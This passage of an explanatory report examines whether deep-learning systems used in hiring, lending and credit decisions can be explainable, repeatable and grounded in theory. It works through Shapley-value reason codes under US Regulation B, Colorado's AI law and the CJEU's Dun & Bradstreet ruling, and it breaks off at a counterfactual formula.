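# Can deep learning meet requirements for explainable, repeatable and theory-grounded high-impact decisions?

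## The three requirements and why deep learning has difficulty with them

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are many layers of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. Lenders, employers and hospitals use it, or would like to, for high-impact decisions, meaning those that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person or put lives at stake. Laws, courts and supervisors commonly set three requirements for such decisions: someone must be able to give the reasons for the decision, repeating the process should produce the same result, and the method should rest on sound science. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether deep learning can meet these requirements.

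In July 2025 Sruti Bhaumik, who has more than ten years' experience in project management, applied to Microsoft for a senior post in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), she and another jobseeker allege that Microsoft screens applicants with software from Eightfold AI, a company that advertises a "deep learning AI" platform. The software scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on how well they match the job, and the plaintiffs say applicants get no chance to see or dispute the score. They allege only "upon information and belief" that the software scored Bhaumik herself. They argue, in Fortune's (2026) summary, that Eightfold owes people the same account of a bad score that a credit rating agency does. Eightfold has asked the court to dismiss the case. According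 to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency.

Whatever the court decides, someone in Bhaumik's position has three questions. Why did I get this answer? Would the same application get the same answer again? Is there any good reason to think the score predicts how well I would do the job?

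### Explainability, repeatability and theory-grounding

Explainability requires that someone can get a truthful account, in terms they understand, of why a system produced an output. The right explanation depends on who is asking. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the people affected, the staff who work with the system, and auditors or outside reviewers, and warns that each group may need a different level of detail. It also notes that European-style data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a landlord's algorithm that recommends rejecting a tenant. The tenant mostly needs to know that the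 problem is a missing rental history, because a tenant can build one. An analyst wants the formula and its coefficients, to enter the tenant's details and see that the result falls below the cut-off. A court also wants to know whether the stated reason is the real one.

Repeatability means that the same system returns the same output when given the same input. Without it, an applicant's outcome could depend on chance, and an auditor would struggle to check the result. People often confuse repeatability with two related ideas. Reproducibility means that an independent party, given the data and the method, obtains the same result, which an opposing expert in court would want to attempt. Stability under retraining means that a model trained again on the same or similar data decides individual cases the same way, which matters to anyone whose employer or bank updates its model.

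A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A network with fixed numbers is repeatable in principle because the same input gives the same answer, but its makers may retrain it, and the new version may refuse a person the old one would have accepted. Language models can give different answers to the same input because they usually pick each next piece of text partly at random. Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI research has a real advantage in reproducibility because anyone can copy code, data and models. But different implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform quite differently, and researchers often change their view of which method is best after broader experiments.

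Theory-grounding is the requirement that a method rest on tested scientific knowledge of what it predicts or measures, beyond correlations in its data. The phrase has at least three senses, and arguments go wrong when people slide between them:

- **A known causal mechanism.** Physics predicts the path of a rocket because physicists know what moves it.
- **A measurement that captures what it claims to.** By the complaint's account, Eightfold ranks people by "likelihood of success" and advertises that it trains on records of who got interviews, offers or hires. Those records show whom employers picked. Whether the people they picked then did the job well is another matter, and somebody has to show the link.
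- **A method with tested error rates.** Here nobody needs to know the mechanism, only how often the method goes wrong, and on what sort of case.

Courts judge expert evidence partly by error rates, while bank supervisors assess a model's conceptual soundness by checking whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. A method can be reliable without being fully understood. In medicine, for example, Nguyen notes that doctors get reliable results from treatments whose workings they understand only in part.

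Deep learning is weakest on mechanism. A network learns whatever regularities help it with its training data, including accidental ones. In a well-known study that Nguyen cites, image classifiers were much better at recognising cows on grass than cows on a beach. Scaling laws provide some theory, letting engineers forecast the average error of a larger network before training it. But no theory can yet determine in general whether a new input is too unlike the training data for the output to be reliable, which matters more than average error to a person with an unusual career.

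### How a neural network computes its output

Take a toy network that scores job applicants. It has two inputs, years of experience and years since the last job, and one hidden unit, a small calculation that sits between input and output. Suppose an applicant has six years of experience and has been out of work for two. The hidden unit multiplies each input by a learned number called a weight, here 0.5 and −1, and adds a learned constant, −0.5:

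0.5 × 6 − 1 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5

If the result is negative, the unit passes on zero. Otherwise it passes on the result unchanged. Engineers call this rule a ReLU, and Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares it to a simple tax system, with a threshold below which a different rule applies. The output step then multiplies by 1.5 and adds 2:

1.5 × 0.5 + 2 = 2.75

The employer interviews everyone who scores 3 or more, so this applicant gets a refusal.

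Those five numbers are set by training, not chosen by a person. Training begins with random values and a file of past applicants whose correct scores are on record. Suppose this applicant's recorded score is 4. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the five numbers would affect the error, usually measured as half the squared difference between the network's score and the recorded one. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on experience rises from 0.5 to about 0.61, the other four numbers change by less, and the applicant's score rises from 2.75 to about 3.92. The program then repeats this with the next record, starting from the new numbers. If the records came in a different order, the corrections would be different and so, in general, would the final network.

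Real networks do the same arithmetic on a much larger scale, with many inputs, many layers, and units that each feed many others. Older spam filters and customer risk models had hundreds or thousands of learned numbers, by Søgaard's count. Large language models have tens or hundreds of billions.

### Why people cannot read the numbers

Opacity, in this debate, means that people cannot tell why a system produced an output. Jenna Burrell's widely used 2016 division, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates for medical AI, distinguishes three causes. First, a company may conceal its system, and a court order can force it to disclose it. Kistler and Bhaumik complain of such "closely-guarded algorithms". Second, the reader may lack the technical knowledge to understand the system, in which case an expert will help. Third, the system can still be opaque to a competent expert with full access,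 because optimisation over a huge number of dimensions does not match the way people reason.

Full access to a neural network does not make it explainable. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that anyone who has a network can print out all its weights and intermediate results. This printout describes the computation completely but is useless for all but the most trivial problems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the same point about experts, who may understand how such a machine works but still be unable to follow its computation because it has so many connections.

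Søgaard thinks that size alone is enough to make a model opaque. His test is to take a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a nested set of if-then questions), add one suspect property of neural networks, and see whether the model becomes opaque. Continuous numbers don't make it opaque, and neither do nonlinear functions like the ReLU or hidden units that combine several inputs. People cope with such combinations all the time, as when they speak of mass instead of volume times density. Size does make the model opaque, since no reader can follow a tree with a million nested questions. Søgaard also offers a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is opaque in this sense.

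Nguyen thinks complexity is not the only reason networks are hard to interpret. Large collections of molecules are complex too, but a molecule has a chemical formula and an electron has mass and spin, whereas the features a network learns have no ready interpretation. The toy network is consistent with either account. Its hidden unit can be described as "experience, less time away", but with two thousand inputs no such description would be possible. Søgaard would attribute this to size, and Nguyen to features that no longer correspond to anything people have a word for. If size is the cause, the obvious remedy is to shrink the network, though at present this doesn't help very much. Søgaard notes that some methods can prune 95% of a network with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

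Explaining how the network learned its numbers is a separate problem. Søgaard argues that even a network with only two learned numbers would be opaque in this respect, because training on thousands or millions of records may have changed each number, in an order that nobody recorded. If two identical networks train on the same data in different orders, their results can depend on quite different records. This makes it hard for an operator to trace a bad decision back to bad data.

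*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that whoever picks the algorithm controls how opaque it is, that the performance gap between opaque and explainable models is often small, and that opacity can be a convenient way to avoid accountability. An employer who says its model is too complicated to explain may well have been able to choose a simpler one.

### Kinds of explanation, and faithfulness

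An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Short decision trees and the toy network are both examples. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose definition Broniatowski quotes, also counts models that obey known structure in their field, such as a rule that the output must never fall when a certain input rises. In such models, explainability and theory-grounding partly overlap. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training by a separate method, often one that feeds the model altered inputs and records the outputs.

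An explanation can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. For the refused applicant in the toy example, a good local explanation is that one year less out of work would have added 1.5 points, giving a score of 4.25 and an interview. A second applicant has the same six years of experience but four years out of work. The hidden unit computes −1.5 and outputs zero, and the score is 2. With one year less out of work, the unit computes −0.5 and still outputs zero, so the score stays at 2 and the first applicant's explanation does not hold for the second.

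A global explanation of the toy model fits in a sentence: everyone gets 2 unless half their experience exceeds their time out of work by more than half a year, in which case both inputs affect the result. Nobody knows how to write such a sentence for a network with a billion parameters, which is largely why local explanations are popular. But their limits are hard to see. Sheh and Monteath warn that, in general, the only way to find where a post-hoc explanation stops matching the model is to keep probing.

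Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. If the employer tells the second applicant that a slightly shorter break would have helped, the applicant will probably believe it, even though it is false. According to Sheh and Monteath, infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. The recipient may be unable to tell whether they have been given that one. Sheh and Monteath don't think this always matters. For example, a service robot that took an odd route can give any plausible explanation that helps its user. But for forensic work and legal compliance they want the true reason, and ICO guidance likewise tells organisations to ensure that their explanation tools represent the system's behaviour accurately.

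The shorter an explanation is, the harder it is to keep faithful to the network. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a one-page summary has to leave out a lot and a half-page summary even more. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that counted most, are about as short as explanations get, and Søgaard cites research that found existing ones unreliable. They can still be useful. Broniatowski reproduces a case in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and a similar highlighting method picked out the snow in the background. That one local explanation was enough for a developer to see that the classifier had learned the wrong thing.

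People can also be wrong about why they made a decision. Søgaard imagines a doctor who, by chance, has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows and now diagnoses it in another such patient. The doctor may sincerely cite the symptoms as the reason even if the eyebrows prompted the diagnosis, since introspection is unreliable and there is no record to check. A neural network does have a record of its computation, including every multiplication. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds machines to a standard that no doctor meets, but it is less helpful to the patient, who cannot read the record.

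### The main answers

Five answers to the title question recur in the literature. Rudin's is to use interpretable models from the start. This goes against the common view, described in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023), that large networks' better predictions make up for their opacity. A second answer is to keep the network and add post-hoc explanations, although these are less faithful to how the model works. A third is to rely on tested performance. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a philosophical version called computational reliabilism, which holds that people may believe an algorithm's results if it yields trustworthy ones most of the time. A fourth is to build in theory, so that known physics or other established knowledge constrains what the model can learn. Finally, engineers can try to prove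 mathematically that a network's outputs stay within stated limits, although Nguyen cautions that such proofs are hard to scale to modern networks and generally need a condition that someone can specify precisely.

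## Refused loans in the United States: reasons computed with Shapley values

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and federal rules called Regulation B detail it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two purposes for the duty. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn where they fell short can correct a mistake or do better next time.

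### What the notice must contain

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes text that gives an applicant who asks within 60 days a right to the reasons within 30. *Reg B Adverse Action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, reproduces Regulation B's wording, which requires the principal reasons and treats statements that the applicant's score was too low as insufficient.

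The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. It says the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It must also give the actual reason even when the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, such as "age of automobile". The notice rule therefore requires explainability but not theory-grounding, and this rule alone does not stop a lender from refusing someone because of the age of their car if it discloses that reason.

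The commentary describes two acceptable methods for picking the reasons, though neither is mandatory. Both require a separate score for each factor, as in a traditional credit scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score or among all applicants. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

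These two methods can disagree. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for length of credit history and 30 for how little of their available credit they use. People just above the pass mark average 45 and 40, so the applicant's shortfalls are 25 and 10, and credit history is the main reason for refusal. All applicants average 35 and 50, so the shortfalls against them are 15 and 20, and the main reason is use of credit. The CFPB would accept either list of reasons. Some of the disagreement that researchers find among modern explanation tools was therefore already possible under the rule before those tools existed.

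In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars about complex models. In Circular 2022-03 it confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when a complex algorithm makes the decision. In Circular 2023-03 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample forms when that was not the real one. Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular among the withdrawn documents, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The withdrawal may not be final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

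Lenders must still give reasons for refusing a loan, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which both remain. The circulars only interpreted it. In April 2026 the CFPB removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discriminatory because of its results, but Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the notice requirements and the official commentary unchanged. A lender therefore still can't use the complexity of its neural network as an excuse for not explaining a refusal, even without the circular that made this explicit.

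### From a score to reason codes

Lenders are interested in more complex models partly because of people with "thin files", who pay their rent and bills on time but have hardly ever borrowed. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which believes that data such as rent payments and bank transactions can significantly improve predictions of default, especially for underserved groups. That is mainly a point about data, and a lender could add rent payments to a scorecard too. Machine learning can also find combinations of factors, such as an uneven income that matters less when the applicant keeps a cash reserve. These combinations also make the reasons for a refusal hard to compute.

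Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues, proposed a way of computing them, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The model estimates the probability p that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. For the calculation, the software converts p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale with no upper or lower limit. A 20% chance of default is −1.39 in log-odds, and a 50% chance is 0.
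2. The lender groups the model's inputs into factors that it can name in a letter. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
3. The lender chooses a reference profile, meaning a real or invented applicant whom the model would approve.
4. Starting from the reference profile, the software switches one factor after another to the applicant's values and records how far each switch moves the score. The effect of a switch can depend on which factors have already changed, so the software goes through every possible order and takes the average for each factor.
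5. The lender picks the factors that contributed most to the refusal and prints a standard phrase, or reason code, for each.

This post-hoc explanation needs only the model's scores, so it works the same way for a neural network as for boosted trees, which are large collections of decision trees that are common in lending. The lender must still make two decisions that don't depend on the model: how to group the inputs and which reference profile to use. Five measures of credit history that each add 0.3 to the score would rank below a factor that adds 0.5 if they were listed separately, but as a group they would rank first with 1.5 if their effects add up. The choice of reference profile also matters a lot.

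### The Shapley formula, and two refused applicants

The averages in step 4 are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a group among its members, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned them into a popular explanation method called SHAP. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the value of input j as:

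Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in J come before j. The term v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The second bracket is the change in that average from revealing input j when the inputs in J are already known. SHAP in this form compares the applicant with a whole population, whereas the Wells Fargo procedure uses one reference profile.

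Take a model with two inputs. It approves an applicant, with output 1, only if their income is at least 40,000 and they have never missed a payment. Otherwise it refuses, with output 0. Half the population meets each condition, independently of the other, so the model approves a quarter of people. Ana fails both conditions. Ben has a clean payment record but earns too little. The average output, depending on what the model is given, is:

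| Known about the applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Income only | 0 | 0 |
| Payment history only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ana's two inputs, income and payment history, can be considered in two orders, each with a weight of one half. In either order, the first input lowers the average from 0.25 to 0 and the second changes nothing. Each input therefore gets −0.125.

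For Ben, revealing income first lowers the average from 0.25 to 0, and revealing his payment history then changes nothing. Revealing payment history first raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing income then lowers it to 0. The Shapley value for income is the average of −0.25 and −0.5, or −0.375, and the value for payment history is the average of 0 and +0.25, or +0.125. For both applicants, the values add up to −0.25, the difference between a refusal (0) and the population average (0.25). Shapley values always add up this way, which is a large part of their appeal.

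Ben can use his values, because income is the only input that counted against him and he would get the loan if he earned 40,000. Ana's notice would correctly give two reasons, income and payment history, but neither the notice nor her two equal values shows that she has to fix both. The model would still refuse her if she only raised her income, or if only the missed payment disappeared from her record. Under a different model, which approved anyone who met at least one of the conditions, Ana would again get two equal values (−0.375 each) and a notice with the same two reasons, but either improvement would be enough.

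The values also shift in ways that Ana would find odd. If she gets her income above 40,000 and applies again, her payment history gets −0.375, three times the earlier figure, although her payment record hasn't changed. The new figure is correct, because a Shapley value is a share of a particular result and depends on everything else in the application.

### Why tools disagree

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the other well-known method. It makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they depend on how widely the engineer lets the copies vary. Suppose Ana earns 20,000. If all the copies closely resemble her application, the model refuses every one, and LIME gives both her income and her payment history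 a weight of zero. If the copies vary more, the model approves some, and both inputs receive weight.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. They also asked data scientists how they handle such conflicts, and the data scientists often said they used an ad hoc rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

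FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models that included logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). To check whether a tool had found the real drivers of a refusal, they changed the features it picked out and measured whether the predicted risk of default moved more than when they changed randomly chosen features. Some tools passed this test even on complex models, but others did worse, and no tool was best at everything. This is good evidence that a careful lender can identify the reasons for a refusal much better than by guessing, though picking more influential features than chance would is a low standard for a legal notice that must not omit any principal reason.

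Estimated Shapley values can also change from one run to the next. Thirty inputs form more than a billion sets, so software often estimates the values from a random sample of them. If a program sampled just one order for Ana, it would attribute the refusal entirely to her income or entirely to her payment history, depending on the draw. Real programs take far more samples, but two factors with similar values can still swap places, so the fourth reason on a notice can drop to fifth and be left off. Günther and colleagues list the instability of the explainer, which Hwang and colleagues studied in 2026, among the ways that post-hoc explanations go wrong.

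With 12 grouped factors and a single reference profile, there are only 4,096 combinations, so a computer can run them all and get the same values every time. That makes the notice repeatable, but the lender still has to choose the reference profile. In their illustration, Nair and colleagues use a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input, which describes an applicant much stronger than approval requires. With that profile, the notice could give "use of available credit" as a reason for refusing someone who uses no more credit than many people the lender approved. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the cut-off, because applicants want to know why they didn't qualify and because one of the CFPB's two methods also compares them with people who only just passed. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice too.

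A lender that wants harmless-looking reasons can also manipulate these explanations.

### Measuring faithfulness

It would help if an auditor could simply measure which explanation is more faithful to the model. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and Shanklin and colleagues show that they conflict. Three of the best known are:

- **Sufficiency.** Keep only the inputs that the explanation picks out. The model's output should stay about the same.
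- **Comprehensiveness.** Remove those inputs and keep the rest. The model's support for its original output should drop.
- **Infidelity.** Change the inputs in various ways, use the explanation's numbers to predict how the score will move, and average the squared errors. Lower is better.

Suppose a lender gives Ana only one reason, her income. The sufficiency test keeps her income the same but gives her a spotless payment record. The model still refuses her, so by this measure the explanation is perfect. The comprehensiveness test gives her a high income but keeps her missed payment. The model refuses her again, so by this measure the explanation is worthless. Infidelity tests the Shapley values behind the notice. Measured against an approved profile, Ana's income and missed payment each have a value of −0.5, which suggests that fixing her income alone would get her halfway to a loan. In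 fact, the model would still refuse her. Fixing both would get her approved, which matches the sum of the two values.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An explanation such as "income" can mean that the refusal depended on income, or that income alone was enough for a refusal, and anyone designing a measure must first choose which meaning to test. They therefore don't think that one measure is right and the others are mistaken. They rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in which altered inputs they compare, what counts as a good result, and how they combine the results. Someone then has to justify those choices for the particular use, based on the form of the notice, the rules about it and its purposes.

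I find no fault with the logic, but it lets a lender choose the measure its own tool does well on.

 

### The lenders' case, and where it fails

Lenders can argue that Shapley values meet all of Regulation B's requirements. The values are computed from the model's actual scores, cover every factor and explain the whole result. The rule doesn't prescribe a method or require lenders to say how a factor mattered, so Ana's lender has no legal duty to tell her in the notice that she must fix both problems.

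The best part of the argument concerns scorecards. Because a scorecard just adds up points, the order in which factors are revealed makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the average. For the applicant with 20 points for credit history, where all applicants average 35, that is −15, the same shortfall as under the CFPB's second method. If the comparison group is instead the people just above the pass mark, the result matches the first method. On this view, Shapley values extend the methods the CFPB already accepts for simple models to complex ones.

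But the extension requires a choice that scorecards did not. On a scorecard, the factor with the largest shortfall is also the one where reaching the average would help most. Once factors interact, these can be different factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. A past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so each interacting factor gets 2, and a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

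If the lender in this example refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference profile, the applicant, at 9.5, is refused. Without the delinquency they would be at 6.5, and without the inquiries at 7, so removing either one alone would still leave them refused. Reducing their use of credit would remove the whole 4 and bring them to 5.5, low enough to pass. A change in credit history would have worked just as well, but the notice lists neither factor. The applicant therefore has no reason to check the figure for use of credit, even if it was a clerical error.

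A notice with four reasons would have included all of them in this example, but a model with 12 factors can produce the same problem at the fourth and fifth places. Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help doesn't work either. Fixing just one of Ana's two problems wouldn't help her, so that method would give her no reasons. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have reversed the decision, would serve both applicants better, but Regulation B doesn't require one.

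The lenders' case is stronger on the rule's wording than on its purpose. The commentary doesn't forbid ranking reasons by their share of the score, but it does bar lenders from leaving out a principal reason, and it doesn't settle what "principal" means for a model with interactions. A lender that used an additive model would not face this question. This is compatible with theorems by Günther and colleagues, which suggest that local explanations are dependable only when the model is already fairly simple.

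### What Colorado adds

Colorado's amended AI law would give the applicant another way to find the clerical error. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers technology that materially influences decisions on lending, jobs, housing and several other matters. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe in plain language what role the technology played. The applicant can also request the personal data the technology used, have factual errors corrected, and ask for meaningful human review.

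None of this requires better reasons than federal law does, since a bank can describe a tool's role without explaining its result. Access to the data could help. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, expects banks to have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. An applicant who goes through it might spot the wrong figure for use of credit, though the notice would not prompt them to look.

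How much lenders must add to their existing refusal letters is unclear. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* reads the law as accepting a federal refusal notice in place of Colorado's. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) says the federal notice is enough only if it includes the extra information on automated tools. The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), supports this narrower reading, because it accepted a federal notice only if the notice also met the state's requirements.

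The timetable is also disputed. The attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold because the AI company xAI had sued over the earlier version of the law. As of 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

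Human review may be the most valuable of the new rights for someone like Ana, because a reviewer could tell her she has two problems to fix. But the reviewer also needs to know why the model refused her. The bill as introduced required that reviewers have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. For a complex model, that information may well come from the same ranked list of Shapley values.

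## A refused phone contract in Austria: explanations that let people contest a decision

An American lender must tell a refused applicant its principal reasons. European data protection law also gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and a company must explain such a decision well enough for them to use that right. The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month.

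The customer, known in the proceedings as CK, had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), recounts the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the check. The firm had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not let her understand how the firm had reached her score.

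CK had won, but she still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, found that the firm had done enough, although the firm had supplied nothing new. CK challenged this finding before Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. It should also disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. These disclosures suit a points-based score, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the firm used a neural network, but the ruling applies to both kinds of system.

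The Vienna court also noticed that the firm's account did not fit the refusal. The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the firm's actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The "equal weighting" explanation was easy to understand, but it seems to have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

### What the court decided

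The Vienna court asked the CJEU in 2022 what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided one about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects. A credit agency could therefore argue that it only calculates a score and its client makes the decision. The CJEU rejected this argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. According to Górski (2026) in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the judgment means that the rules apply to an agency's score if the client "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

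The CJEU ruled in CK's own case on 27 February 2025. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because it mentions one explicitly only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. The court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them.

The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so the law requires the explanation to be faithful. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. If the Vienna court establishes that the actual profiling differed from the "equal weighting" result, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.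 CK can also use her ordinary right of access to obtain the profile and check that its data are correct.

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the CJEU suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU does not require this form of explanation.

The CJEU held that a company need not disclose everything to the customer, but can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. It left the outcome of the case to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment*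 (2025).

Under the ruling, CK is entitled to a faithful explanation, but the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let her verify one herself. If a company sends her a short, clear account of a complex model, she can't tell from the account whether it is true. An authority or court may have to examine the model for her.

National courts will also have to give more attention to individual results. Górski reports that Amsterdam's appeal court accepted an explanation of how a system weights factors across all cases, without the reasons for the particular decision. That is hard to reconcile with a person's right to an explanation of their own result. A model might generally give income half the weight and still refuse someone mainly because of their credit history.

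### Other European rights to an explanation

Two newer EU laws overlap with the GDPR. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers loans, and the AI Act covers AI systems in several fields.

| Provision | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
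| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A check of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A company bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
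| AI Act, Article 13 | A provider supplies a high-risk system to a company that will use it | Information that helps the company interpret the output, with no direct right for the customer |

Górski notes that the directive's threshold is lower than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be involved. A bank can't avoid the directive by having an employee make the final decision. The directive probably wouldn't have helped CK, though, because it covers consumer credit and she was refused a phone contract.

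Article 86 probably adds nothing for borrowers. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the directive applies instead for credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more in recruitment, which the AI Act also treats as high-risk and where a person often makes the final choice after seeing a score.

The directive also has a requirement close to theory-grounding. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. A European lender that refused someone because of the age of their car would therefore have to show why the car's age is relevant to the person's finances, which the American notice rule does not require.

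The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 86 apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so those duties may start later.

### How software finds a counterfactual explanation

Paragraph 62 describes a counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell brought the idea to wide attention in 2017, partly as a way to help people contest decisions without needing to know how the model works internally.

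In its strict form, a counterfactual is the smallest change that works. Günther and colleagues write the task like this:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x₀ + v) ≠ c(x₀)

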